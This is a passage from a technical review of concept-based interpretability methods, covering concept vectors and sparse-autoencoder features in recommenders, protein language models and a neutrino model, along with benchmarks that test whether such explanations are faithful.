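| Comedy | 62.0% | 67.6% |
| Horror | 79.0% | 83.3% |
| Monsters (merged) | 71.8% | 89.2% |
| Relationship (merged) | 63.4% | 84.0% |

The gains for merged tags are about twice the gain for "odd year", which is good evidence that the method can separate real differences in meaning. The gains for genres are smaller than the gain for "odd year", so they are not evidence that people mean different things by a genre such as "horror".

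The most direct test used a dataset in which 100 people compared films on 60 attributes, 36 of which were also MovieLens tags. The measure was

(agreements − disagreements) / (agreements + disagreements)

with large differences counted double. Without grouping, the CAVs learned from tags scored between 0.19 and 0.24, so they agreed with the raters about 60% of the time. Fitting to pairs was no better than an ordinary classifier on this common measure (0.199 against 0.226 for the simple film vectors), and Göpfert and colleagues conclude that thresholds matter little here.

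Grouping raised the score for pairs from 0.199 to 0.388, but that figure is inflated. The researchers assigned each rater to the group that best explained the rater's comparisons, then scored the CAV on the same comparisons. Choosing the group this way raises the score even if the vectors are meaningless. If two vectors each have an independent 50% chance of matching a single comparison, at least one will match it 75% of the time. The advantage shrinks as raters make more comparisons, but the researchers could easily have removed it by using half of each rater's comparisons to choose the group and the other half to score the CAV.

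Better examples helped more than grouping. Without grouping, CAVs trained on direct comparisons by 80 of the raters scored 0.523 on the other 20, although this test covered all 60 attributes.

### Asking for "more" or "less"

Göpfert and colleagues then simulated dialogues in which the system shows ten items and the user either accepts one or asks for, say, "more funny" or "less violent". The system responds by moving the user's vector along the CAV:

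u ← u + αc

where α is negative for "less". Each film's score changes by α(c · v), so after a request for "more funny", the films furthest along the "funny" direction gain the most. The dialogue can run for 25 requests, with smaller steps as it goes on.

With simulated users, the recommendations improved over successive requests and then levelled off. More accurate CAVs led to faster improvement and better final recommendations. This was a reasonable test because the users judged items by their true properties, while the system had only its CAVs.

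The MovieLens version of the test was easier. The researchers took people who had rated at least 50 films and treated their learned vectors as their true tastes. The system then had to start again from the average user's vector. Its recommendations improved here too, but the simulated users interpreted tags using the system's own CAVs, so they and the system always agreed on what each tag meant. With 164 directions in a space of 50 dimensions, a user can also move their vector almost anywhere, so random vectors labelled with random words would probably have worked as well. Göpfert and colleagues say that studies of real users' requests are critical.

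### Naming features found without tags

Since 2025, most concept work on recommenders has used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and researchers have named the features in several ways. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025) matched features to film genres by correlation. The best feature for each genre had an average correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.20 for the best single activation. The correlation ranged widely by genre, including 0.71 for horror and 0.29 for crime. Animation and children's films had the same best feature, so naming it after only one of those genres would be incomplete.

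Other researchers have a language model name each feature from the items that activate it most. In *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems* (Arviv, Elisha and colleagues, 2025), all of the top 50 films for the "comedy" and "horror" features of a dot-product recommender belonged to those genres, but only 52% of the top films for the "crime" feature were crime films. Checking only the top films doesn't show how many films in a genre the feature misses. The best comedy feature that Klenitskiy and colleagues found, for example, was active for only 55% of comedies.

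In *From Knots to Knobs*, Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026) used MovieLens tags to name features. "Quentin Tarantino" and "James Bond" activated distinctive sets of features, while "boring" had one of the least distinctive patterns. This may be because people find different films boring, or because boring films have little in common.

Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, first tested an SAE on artificial data, where they knew which concepts it should find. They defined 75 kinds of shopper, such as "dog lover" and "new parent", and had a language model write purchase histories for 100,000 artificial customers who each combined a few of them. An SAE trained on a recommender's vectors for these customers recovered directions for 73 of the 75. In a simpler version of the test, the partly random SAE that Korznikov and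 colleagues had used as a baseline performed as well as a fully trained one only when the dictionary was very large relative to the vectors. This result is more favourable to trained SAEs than that of Korznikov and colleagues, but Kozaczuk and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison on real data.

Kozaczuk and colleagues used the named features to find real shoppers who had recently had a child or moved house, and checked the results against a survey. These people were 5.3 times as common among the selected users as among users in general, compared with 4.75 times for an older statistical method. The names therefore carry real information about the shoppers, but the test doesn't show whether a recommender uses the features. The researchers warn that the features also create a privacy risk by making sensitive facts easier to infer.

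### Whether steering does what the name promises

Klenitskiy and colleagues tested features by setting each one to different values and counting the genres in each user's top ten recommendations. For all five features tested, the share of films in the feature's genre rose steadily with its value. Raising the "fantasy" feature also brought in more adventure films, but raising the "western" feature increased only westerns. A general disturbance of the model would be unlikely to have such a specific effect. Moderate changes usually reduced recommendation accuracy by less than 10%, but large ones could reduce it severely.

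They also steered with a linear classifier trained on genre labels, which is essentially a CAV. Its correlation with genres was much higher, averaging 0.70, but it steered no better overall, so a direction that matches its label more closely evidently does not always steer better.

Spišák and colleagues found a sharper mismatch between how selective features were and how well they steered recommendations. To imitate a user who knows what they want, they steered each user towards the tag that stood out most among films hidden from the model. In one recommender, mild steering produced more films with that tag and kept the list relevant. In another, boosting the feature that best represented each tag failed completely because many tags shared the same feature. Choosing the feature most unique to the tag helped only partly. Yet this second recommender had the most selective features by one of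 their measures.

A much weaker result comes from *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter, 2026), which studied a recommender for Amazon's fashion products. A language model's labels linked six of 50 features to women's clothing. Increasing these features by half raised the share of women's items from 53% to 54%, and halving them lowered it to 52%. Each of the 50 users in the test received 50 recommendations, so the average list changed by about half an item either way. Alfasi and colleagues describe this as causal validation, but they didn't test whether changing six other features would have a similar effect.

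Arviv and colleagues changed an item's vector instead of a user's. They raised a genre feature in Bob Dylan's vector until he entered the top 30 for listeners who mainly prefer metal, contemporary pop or electronic music. In a dot-product model, pushing an artist along any direction raises the score for every user whose vector points partly the same way, so Dylan's score was bound to rise for some listeners. A test of the feature's genre label would check whether his score rose much less for everyone else. Arviv and colleagues also found a feature that responds to popular items of any genre, and *From Insight to Intervention* (2026) uses such steering to control a recommender's bias towards popular items.

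### Profiles that users can edit

The nearest equivalent to a concept bottleneck model is a recommender with a written profile of the user. In *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (Öncel, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), one model describes the trailers, songs or product photographs a user has chosen, and another condenses the descriptions into a short text about the user's taste. The user can read and edit this text, and the system can make recommendations from it.

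The researchers tested the system by having a language model add a concept to a profile or remove one, then measuring how the recommendations changed. They report that these edits steer the recommendations effectively. The concepts came from the same tags used to train the part of the system that reads the profile, so requests in a user's own words may work less well. For users with a known history, the system can also replace the text with a vector learned from their past choices, which improves accuracy. In that mode the profile no longer determines the recommendations, though it may still describe the user well.

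The users in these steering tests were simulated or came from old records. Spišák and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people benefited from having some control over a recommender, but those studies used other controls, such as sliders for how danceable the music should be. A direct test would give some people sliders labelled with the features' names and others the same sliders with the names shuffled, then ask both groups whether they got what they wanted.

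## Protein and neutrino models

Researchers can check SAE features in protein and neutrino models against more than human judgment. A laboratory can measure whether a protein binds zinc or how much heat it withstands, and physicists who simulate a neutrino's passage through a detector know exactly which direction it came from. Protein researchers have mostly checked whether the features' names are accurate. The neutrino study also tested which features the model uses, and found that the model's main prediction hardly depends on some well-validated ones.

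### Matching protein features to a database

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns from millions of these strings. Most of this work uses ESM-2. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) explains that ESM-2's training hides about 15% of the amino acids, and the model predicts them from the rest. To do this well, the model has to learn patterns that evolution has preserved, such as which amino acids tend to occur together where a protein binds a metal. Each layer represents every amino acid in the chain as a list of activations, 320 in the smallest version.

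In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs with 10,240 features on each of that version's six layers. To name the features, they used Swiss-Prot, a database in which curators record what is known about each protein, including the location of its binding sites and domains (parts that fold as a unit). They compared every feature with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts using F1, the combination of precision and recall also used for GraphCast's cyclone features.

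Simon and Zou calculated recall by counting a domain as found if a feature is active anywhere inside it, rather than by the share of its amino acids the feature covers. One feature is active at only two positions in the tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long. Every position it flags is correct, but it covers only 1.1% of the domain's amino acids, so its F1 would be about 0.02 if calculated the usual way. Under their method it is 1. This is reasonable for finding specialised features, but the feature's label names the whole domain although the feature represents only two positions in it.

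A feature counted as matched if its F1 was above 0.5 both on the proteins used to find the match and on 25,000 others. In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a concept, compared with at most 46 single activations. (A later review, *From conservation scores to language models*, gives the number of features as 2,309.) The features covered up to 143 different concepts, while the single activations covered 15.

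Comparing 2,548 with 46 exaggerates the difference, because there are 32 times as many features as activations. About 25% of the features matched a concept, compared with 14% of the activations. The wider range of concepts the features matched is better evidence that the SAE separates information that single activations mix together, though a larger dictionary also has more chances to match a rare concept. A linear classifier fitted to all the activations would be a fairer comparison, as with GraphCast's cyclone feature.

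The control with a random model is more convincing. Simon and Zou shuffled the numbers within each of ESM-2's weight matrices and trained new SAEs on the shuffled model. These SAEs had as many features and used the same proteins. Hundreds of their features matched single amino acids, but none matched a more complex Swiss-Prot concept. The more complex matches therefore depend on what ESM-2 learned. *RumiFold* (2026), which describes a language model trained to fold proteins, used an untrained SAE as its control instead. Its labelling rule gave labels to 13.7% of the trained SAE's features and 1.1% of the untrained SAE's, a much wider gap than Korznikov and colleagues found with an automated interpretability score.

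A feature can have an F1 above 0.5 and still be given the wrong name. Simon and Zou describe three features that all matched the barrel-shaped part of a particular bacterial receptor, with scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. Only the first is specific to that receptor, while the other two respond to barrel-shaped proteins in general. Hou, Liu and Shen (2025), in *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, describe a more extreme case, in which one feature matched 17 different motifs (short patterns with a known function), all found at the end of the protein chain. Someone who had tested only one of these motifs would have named the feature after it, with apparently excellent accuracy. The feature also responds to more than the end of the chain, since it was active in 96% of proteins with a known motif there but only 39% of random proteins.

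Swiss-Prot is also not fully independent of ESM-2, because its curators infer many annotations from a protein's similarity to better-studied ones, and ESM-2 learns from the same similarities. Simon and Zou also split the proteins at random, so close relatives could end up in different subsets.

Independent researchers have tested one named feature of Evo 2, a DNA model, on new data. The model's developers had linked the feature to prophages, viruses that have inserted themselves into a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA* reports that the feature picks out prophages cleanly in some genomes but is noisy or active in the wrong places in others. Its average score was 0.636, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations. The feature's name is roughly right, but a biologist would need to check it before relying on it for a new genome.

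### Names written by a language model

Swiss-Prot has labels for fewer than a fifth of the features across ESM-2's layers, so researchers also have language models describe them. In a 2025 *PNAS* study, Onkar Gujral and colleagues at MIT expanded a representation of around 480 activations into one of about 20,000 features, according to MIT News' *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*. The language model Claude then compared the features with known facts about each protein and described them in plain English. The features most often represented protein families and certain functions, including several metabolic processes.

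The biophysicist James Fraser, who was not involved, doubts that this settles what the features mean. "We've got AI interpreting AI," he told Lius in *Researchers Decode How Protein Language Models Think, Making AI More Transparent*. Simon and Zou partly address this doubt with a test in which Claude described 1,200 features, then used each description to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the feature. The median correlation with the true values was 0.72. The descriptions therefore help predict which proteins activate a feature, but the test doesn't check whether they identify the right part of the protein.

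### Steering a protein model

Simon and Zou used collagen, in which every third amino acid is a glycine, to test whether ESM-2 uses its features. They gave the model a seven-position sequence with a glycine at the second position and a blank at the fifth. They increased the activation of features that normally respond to such repeating glycines, but only at the second position. This raised the model's predicted probability of glycine at the blank, three positions later. Three other features, which respond to glycine in general, changed the prediction only at the position where the researchers increased them.

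This comparison is a good control because all six features concern glycine and only those named for the repeat had the effect at a distance. But it supports the names of only three features out of thousands, and the pattern they describe is one of the simplest in biology. Simon and Zou say that more complex concepts lack a clear measure of success. One possible measure would be to suppress a zinc-binding feature at one of the amino acids that hold the zinc, then check whether the model assigns lower probability to the others.

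*Sparse Autoencoders in Protein Engineering Campaigns* reports that holding features at fixed values or removing them while a model generated enzymes increased the enzymes' predicted activity. A prediction alone does not establish whether the real enzymes would work better.

### Evidence from the laboratory

None of these studies used a named feature to make a prediction and then tested it with a new laboratory experiment. Several compared features with existing measurements. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* used laboratory data on proteins with one amino acid changed. The more positions at which a change silenced a named feature, the more function the protein had lost. The researchers had not used those measurements to find the features, so this is fair evidence that the features track something biologically important.

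Hou and colleagues used measurements from 412 protein domains to select the 1,404 of 40,960 features that together best predicted how a mutation affects stability. On domains held out of the selection, which shared less than 30% of their sequence with the others, the predictions had a median correlation of 0.61 with measured stability, compared with 0.44 when all the features were kept and 0.43 for ESM-2 itself. This is a strong test of prediction because the domains were held out. It is weaker evidence for the features, because ESM-2 had not learned from stability data and almost any method that used such data might have improved on it. Hou and colleagues also used the features to design more stable domains, but evaluated the designs only by computer.

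In *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, Murakami, Hashidate and Matsunaga (2026) retrained ESM-2 to predict the temperature at which nanobodies, a kind of small antibody, lose their shape. Features that mattered to the prediction corresponded to known causes of stability, such as certain chemical bonds, and to amino acids that nobody had linked to stability. Physical simulations supported some of these new candidates. This is a real check because the simulations don't depend on ESM-2, but Murakami and colleagues present the candidates as hypotheses that still need testing.

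Biohub, a research organisation that has used SAE features to build an atlas of 6.8 billion proteins, offers the closest thing to laboratory confirmation. In Benchling's interview *Behind the Model*, Biohub's Sal Candido describes TMEM65, a protein linked to mitochondrial disease whose function was unknown. In the atlas it resembled proteins that carry ions across membranes, and experiments have since shown that it exchanges sodium for calcium. However, the experiments were not designed to test the atlas, and Biohub would naturally choose a successful example. Judging the atlas would require a list of predictions made in advance, including those that turned out wrong.

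Simon and Zou also found a protein that strongly activated a feature for a motif called the Nudix box, though Swiss-Prot did not label the protein with that motif. Another database, InterPro, does list the motif for that protein. This shows that features can help fill gaps in a database, but the evidence here came from a second database rather than an experiment.

### Physical concepts in a neutrino model

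IceCube is a neutrino detector made of light sensors frozen into the Antarctic ice. When a neutrino hits the ice, the particles it produces give off a faint flash, and physicists work out the neutrino's direction from when and where the sensors detected light. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) studies PolarBERT, a model that estimates this direction. It reads up to 127 light pulses per event and condenses them into a summary of 256 numbers. A smaller network, the direction head, then computes the direction from the summary alone. Interventions on the summary are therefore easy to interpret, because information removed from it can't reach the head by another route.

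They trained an SAE with 1,024 features on the summaries of simulated events. Replacing a summary with the SAE's reconstruction changed the predicted direction by 0.65° on average, compared with about 56° when they replaced it with the average summary. The SAE therefore keeps nearly all the information the direction head uses.

Most features matched none of the concepts the researchers tested. The clearest match was a "bright-clean" feature, which is active when an event produces a lot of light and few auxiliary pulses. The detector flags a pulse as auxiliary when no neighbouring sensor detected light at about the same time, so these pulses are more likely to be noise. The feature separated bright, clean events from dim ones dominated by auxiliary pulses with an AUC of 0.91 on events not used to find it. The AUC fell to 0.79 when the researchers compared only events with similar brightness,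 pulse counts and true directions. The feature also separated bright from dim events when all were clean (AUC 0.82), which is why its name includes both properties.

Edits to the input also supported the name "bright-clean". Adding artificial auxiliary pulses to an event lowered the bright-clean feature's activation and raised that of a feature for auxiliary activity. Randomly removing pulses also lowered the bright-clean feature's activation. A similar bright-clean feature appeared in all four SAEs trained from different random seeds and passed the full set of checks in three, while the auxiliary feature passed in only one.

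### Encoded but hardly used

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then measured how removing the features from the summary changed the direction head's error. Removing the bright-clean feature raised the error by 0.034°, about the same as removing unrelated features that are active equally often (0.024°). Even if the whole increase came from the roughly 14% of events in which the feature is active, the error in those events would have risen by only a quarter of a degree. Inserting the values typical of clean events into events full of auxiliary pulses didn't change the predicted direction.

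A null result like this could mean that the intervention is too weak to affect anything. To show otherwise, the researchers trained a second small network, the uncertainty head, on the same summaries. Its task was to predict how wrong the direction head would be, as

log(1 + error in degrees)

They then repeated the removals:

| Features removed | Change in direction error | Change in predicted log error |
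| --- | --- | --- |
| Bright-clean | +0.03° | +0.31 |
| Bright-clean and a second "clean" feature | +0.03° | +0.32 |
| 194 features that weaken as auxiliary pulses increase | −0.02° | +0.78 |
| Auxiliary activity | 0.00° | −0.059 |
| 135 features that strengthen as auxiliary pulses increase | −0.01° | −0.085 |

A change of 0.31 multiplies (1 + predicted error) by e^0.31, or about 1.36, so a predicted error of 10° would rise to about 14° (11 × 1.36 − 1). Removing all 194 features would raise the same 10° to about 23°. These increases make sense, since an event that no longer looks clean should seem harder to reconstruct. The clean features had far larger effects than matched controls, and these effects recurred with all four SAEs.

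This is unusually clear evidence that a model can encode a concept without using it for its main output, because removing the features from the shared summary has a large effect on one head and almost none on the direction head. The result also makes physical sense, since a bright, clean flash affects how well you can determine a neutrino's direction but does not indicate what that direction is.

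The brightness information in PolarBERT's summary is probably left over from earlier training. Before the model learned to predict directions, it learned to predict an event's total light from the same summary. A linear regression could recover 99.7% of the variation in total light at that stage and 96.0% after the model had learned directions, which suggests that the information has begun to fade.

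With one of the four SAEs, however, removing the large group of clean features changed the direction by about 10°, because the group included a feature that the SAE needs to reconstruct the summary properly. Every SAE has such a feature. Its average activity rises with an event's brightness, but it doesn't reliably separate bright events from dim ones, and raising or lowering it makes the direction worse. Its average activity alone would have seemed to prove that the direction head uses brightness.

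The named features also don't contain all the information about brightness and cleanliness, so the direction head might still use the rest. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues checked for this by finding the direction in the summary that the head is most sensitive to overall. Its cosine similarity with the best direction for predicting total light was at most 0.1, about what two random directions in 256 dimensions might have. But for a typical event, this overall direction captured almost none of the head's sensitivity, so the check could miss any use of brightness or cleanliness that varies from event to event.

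### What the uncertainty estimate adds

The uncertainty head lets physicists keep only the events whose directions they can trust. The median error was 51.3° over all test events, but 3.2° for the 20% with the lowest predicted uncertainty and 11.2° for the half with the lowest. Selecting events by brightness instead gave median errors of 20.2° for the brightest 20% and 37.7° for the brightest half.

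Choosing events by brightness alone is a weak baseline. A classifier that combined brightness with four other simple properties separated the best-reconstructed quarter of events from the worst with an AUC of 0.787. The uncertainty head did clearly better, with an AUC of 0.925.

The SAE was not necessary for this result. The head learned from all 256 numbers in the summary, and a plain linear regression on them did equally well. The bright-clean feature alone was a poor guide because it is inactive in most events. The SAE was useful because it gave a hint that the summary held unused information about event quality, and later showed that the head relies on that information. That could matter with real IceCube data, where nobody knows a neutrino's true direction and physicists need some other reason to trust a selection. So far, all the tests have used simulated events.

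## Tests of the methods themselves

When a concept explanation looks wrong, the error may be in the model or in the explanation, and in a real application it is often impossible to tell which. Several groups have therefore tested the methods on networks whose correct explanation they knew in advance.

### Images with a known answer

Nicolson and colleagues created a set of artificial images, called Elements, to test concept-based explanation methods. Each image contains several shapes that vary in properties such as colour, size, texture and position. The researchers choose what defines a class, for example "contains a striped triangle". To classify these images accurately, a network has to detect a shape that is both striped and triangular, so the researchers know what a correct explanation should include.

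In the simplest case, where all combinations of colour, shape and texture were equally common, TCAV gave the right answer. Only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores for this class across several layers. In a second version of the data, where only triangles could be red, "red" also had a high score, although the class has nothing to do with colour.

Nicolson and colleagues call the score for red misleading, because the network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test images. They are probably right, but this check doesn't rule out that the network uses red. Everything red in these data is a triangle, so the network could use red as extra evidence for a triangle and still recognise striped triangles of every other colour. Testing it on red striped squares, which it had never seen, would settle the matter, because a network that uses red would tend to mistake them for striped triangles.

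The scores for Elements also contradicted each other between layers. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next. The positive score is wrong because a cross is not evidence of a square, but the classifiers' accuracy did not reveal the error, since they detected the shapes with over 93% accuracy at every layer. In 23% of concept-class pairs, the influence in at least a quarter of the layers had the opposite direction to the rest, a larger share than for everyday photographs.

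BIM, an older benchmark from *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019), uses real photographs. Yang and Kim pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into ten kinds of scene, then trained one network to classify the object and another to classify the scene. Removing the objects cut the first network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, about chance, while the second network's accuracy rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. A sound method should rate the objects as far more important to the first network than to the second. TCAV showed the largest difference in importance between the networks of the methods tested, just ahead of Grad-CAM.

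A finer test varied how many of the ten kinds of scene contained a dog, with bamboo forests always among them. When dogs appeared in one to six kinds of scene, removing the dog lowered the network's accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 percentage points. When dogs appeared in seven or more, accuracy fell by at most two points, because a dog was no longer much help in identifying the scene. TCAV scores followed this pattern more closely than any other method's. But accuracy fell either a lot or hardly at all, so a method could do well here by separating these two cases, without measuring degrees of importance.

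BIM is also an easy test for TCAV. The positive examples for "dog" were scenes with a pasted dog and the negatives were scenes without one, so the two sets differed in little except the dog. Medical examples with and without a concept usually differ in other ways too. Yang and Kim do not guarantee that a method that does well on their images will explain natural images correctly.

### Choosing the concept examples

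Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained one scene classifier twice, using two public collections of labelled photographs. They fitted one CAV to each collection for each of 32 concepts. The classifiers used to derive these vectors performed well, with average AUCs of 0.92 and 0.88, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. For "rock", the similarity was slightly negative.

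They compared the vectors, not the TCAV scores, so we don't know how much the scores would differ. Some of the difference may be noise, which one could measure by fitting vectors to two halves of the same collection. But other methods gave clearly different explanations with the two collections. One that predicts the network's answer from the labelled concepts explained "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal and ice rink with one collection, and by plaything and road with the other. Another, which names individual activations, gave very different names to 60 of 123, including one that it named "pool table" with one collection and "horse" with the other.

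Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the collections differ too much in content. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of the images in one collection and 0.5% of those in the other. The researchers recommend concept examples that resemble the model's training data. This is often hard in medicine, and the lymph node study described earlier learned its concepts from breast tissue.

They also question whether networks recognise the concepts in the first place. A network may not recognise a bathroom by first recognising a toilet or a bathtub, since classifiers picked out bathrooms better than either object. On a scale from 0 to 100 for how well a classifier picks out a category, adjusted for how common the category is, "bathroom" scored 43.3, "toilet" 39.9, "shower" 18.8 and "bathtub" 11.1. The median was 7.6 for concepts and 37.5 for scenes. In a standard set of bird photographs, it was 2.3 for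 concepts and 65.9 for species.

The comparison favours the classes, because a whole network was trained to recognise the scenes, while only a linear classifier on top of an existing network was trained to recognise the concepts. A network can also use evidence that it detects unreliably, since many weak hints of a bathroom may add up to a confident answer. I therefore doubt Ramaswamy and colleagues' claim that a concept has to be easier to learn than the class. But their numbers are a good reason to ask for an intervention before believing that a network relies on a concept it can barely detect.

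Finally, they tested explanations on 125 online workers, split into four groups. Three of the groups marked which concepts they saw in a photograph, from a list of 8, 16 or 32, and an explanation turned these marks into a prediction of the network's answer, out of four possible answers. The fourth group saw example images instead and guessed directly:

| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Network's answer predicted correctly |
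| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| 10 example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

The differences in the last column are small compared with the variation between participants, so concepts had little or no advantage over example images. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts, but this limit is based mainly on what people said they preferred. When asked to choose an explanation, 82% chose one with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% chose one with 64. Recognition was worse with 16 concepts than with 8, and the study didn't test it above 32. Specialists may cope with more concepts in their own field. The knee X-ray model is well within the limit with ten concepts, but the bird models use 112.

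### Vectors that miss the concept

Two accurate classifiers for the same concept can point in almost unrelated directions, because a classifier's weights only have to separate the examples and may rely on activations that have nothing to do with the concept. Suppose one activation contains the concept plus some noise, and a second contains only the same noise. Subtracting the second from the first removes the noise, so a classifier will learn a vector close to (0.71, −0.71). But adding the concept to an image changes only the first activation, so the true direction is (1, 0).

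Suppose the model's output depends only on the second activation, so the gradient is (0, 1) and the concept has no effect on the output. The sensitivity along the classifier's vector is still −0.71 for every input, which gives a TCAV score of 0 and suggests a strong negative influence.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, analyse this error and propose correcting it by subtracting the average activations of the negative examples from those of the positive examples. In the example above this gives (1, 0), because the noise averages out. To test the method, they edited images, for instance by stamping a time onto photographs of skin lesions, and took the resulting change in activations as the true direction. In the network they examined layer by layer, the difference of averages was closer to the true direction than the classifiers' vectors were at every layer.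 The classifiers still separated the examples better, so high accuracy on held-out data does not guarantee that a vector points the right way.

They also generated cartoon birds in which a single part, such as the beak, defines each species and all other parts vary at random. A network has to use the defining part to identify the species, so that part's TCAV score should be far from 0.5. With the difference of averages, the score was as far from 0.5 as possible in all three networks tested, and with classifiers it was in only one. However, this measure treats scores of 0 and 1 as equally good, even though 0 would mean that the part counts against the species it defines.

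More accurate vectors also helped to remove a shortcut. One network had learned to associate the time stamp with melanoma, and its accuracy was 54% when every test image had a stamp. Training it to ignore the stamp's direction raised this to 60% with the best classifier vector and to 73% with the difference of averages. Accuracy on clean images, however, fell from 84% to 76%. None of the vectors improved this network's accuracy when the method was applied to real sticking plasters in the photographs.

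The difference of averages is also much faster to compute. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) uses essentially the same vector and reports that it takes, on average, a 46th of the time a classifier's vector takes, varies less between runs and leads to the same insights. The last finding seems to contradict Pahde and colleagues. However, *FastCAV* shows that the two vectors coincide under certain assumptions, one of which is that the noise is equally strong in every direction. In the example with two activations, the noise affects both together, which violates that assumption, so both findings can be right.

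Neither method corrects for bad examples, such as horse pictures that all contain fences, and someone could tamper with the examples. Brown and Kvinge (2021), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, subtly altered the concept images without changing the model. TCAV then rated "corgi" as important for recognising honeycombs, and rated "scaly" as much less important for recognising snakes than before. Images altered for one network also hid the importance of stripes for zebras in two other networks. The strength of the effect depended on the concept, the class and the layer.

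Brown and Kvinge repeated the analysis with 70 different sets of negative images and the false results persisted, so the repeat runs that TCAV users rely on would not have revealed the tampering. An auditor who receives the model and the concept images from the same developer should repeat the test with images from an independent source.

### Random networks and random seeds

Sparse autoencoders don't require researchers to choose concept examples, but someone or something still has to name their features. Comparisons with random networks show that a convincing name is weak evidence of what a network has learned.

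Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and fixed part of the SAE at random values. These SAEs scored almost as well on interpretability as fully trained ones, as described earlier, and came within 3–8% of them when a classifier had to detect a property from five features. When the random directions could move slightly during training, the SAEs preserved the language model's predictions about as well as fully trained ones, and sometimes better.

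*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* randomised the language model instead and trained ordinary SAEs on it. These SAEs often scored about as well as SAEs trained on trained models, both on interpretability and on how accurately they reconstructed the activations, across many model sizes and several ways of randomising the weights. This is probably because a random network still passes on much of its input, so an SAE can find a feature that responds to one particular word. Such a feature is easy to describe but reflects nothing the model has learned.

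The researchers therefore recommend routinely using random baselines and measuring how abstract a feature is. The protein study came close to doing both when it checked which kinds of concept a shuffled model's features could still match.

The features an SAE learns also change with the random seed. Paulo and Belrose found this in several layers of three language models. TopK SAEs varied more than an older type, even with the same number of active features. Paulo and Belrose advise treating features as a useful way to break up a model's activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that an SAE can function well without having reproducible features.

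Some of this variation may be harmless. Suppose a model represents wind direction in a plane formed by two activations. One SAE might describe the plane by the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another by (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). No feature in one SAE has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with a feature in the other, yet both SAEs capture the whole plane. Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs trained on artificial data recovered the right space but divided it differently with each seed. In real language models, the unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

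All this matters when someone names a feature after its best match. A search of 4,000 features for "cyclone" will always produce a best match, even in an SAE trained on a random network. It is more informative to report how much higher the best match scores than the best match from the same search on a random network. The researcher should also repeat the search with other seeds, as one of the GraphCast studies did. If a group of features recurs across seeds but the individual features do not, it makes more sense to name the group, and to remove the whole group when testing whether the model uses it.

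### Exact sums, audits and prediction tests

One response to these problems is to build a network that computes its answer from the features. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, put an SAE in the middle of an image classifier and let the later layers see only what the SAE rebuilds. Those layers are of a special type that has no constant terms, so the score for each class is exactly a sum of contributions from the features:

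class score = Σ w_k(u) × u_k

Here u_k is the activation of feature k, and its weight w_k depends on all the activations u. In one example, a feature for yellow contributed 4.3% of the score for "school bus". The design reduced accuracy by less than 3% on a standard set of photographs.

Even when the contributions add up exactly to the score, a feature's contribution may not equal the change in score from removing it, because removing it also changes the weights. For example, the score (a + b)² equals (a + b)a + (a + b)b, so each feature has a weight of a + b. With a = 1 and b = 3, the score is 16 and the contributions are 4 and 12. Removing a lowers the score to 9, a change of 7, although its contribution was 4.

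A deletion test is therefore necessary, and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues ran one. When they removed features in order of contribution, accuracy fell faster than when they used rankings from other methods, so the contributions are a good guide to what the network uses. At one layer, much of the fall came from a few features that contribute to every decision. Even when the researchers left those features in place, removing features by contribution still lowered accuracy fastest.

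The features in this design still get their names afterwards. An automatic naming method gave the name "flexible" to a feature that responds to people's limbs. In one study, 38 volunteers rated the features as easier to interpret than the network's individual activations, but this doesn't show that they interpreted the features correctly. An SAE trained with another seed might also divide the same score among different features, and their contributions would add up to that score just as exactly.

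Checking concept names requires a different test, and one concept may pass it while another in the same system fails. Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) therefore audit each concept separately in *ConceptSMILE*. They blacked out parts of 40 retinal photographs and recorded how the outputs for "lesion", "blood vessels" and "optic disc" changed in two systems, one that outlines structures in the image and a language model that can also read images. To measure faithfulness, they correlated how much of a concept's evidence they had covered with how much its output changed.

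For the language model, the correlation for blood vessels was significant in all four datasets, ranging from 0.58 to 0.71, but it was never significant for lesions or the optic disc. For the outlining system, only three of the twelve correlations were significant under one way of weighting the blacked-out images, and four under another.

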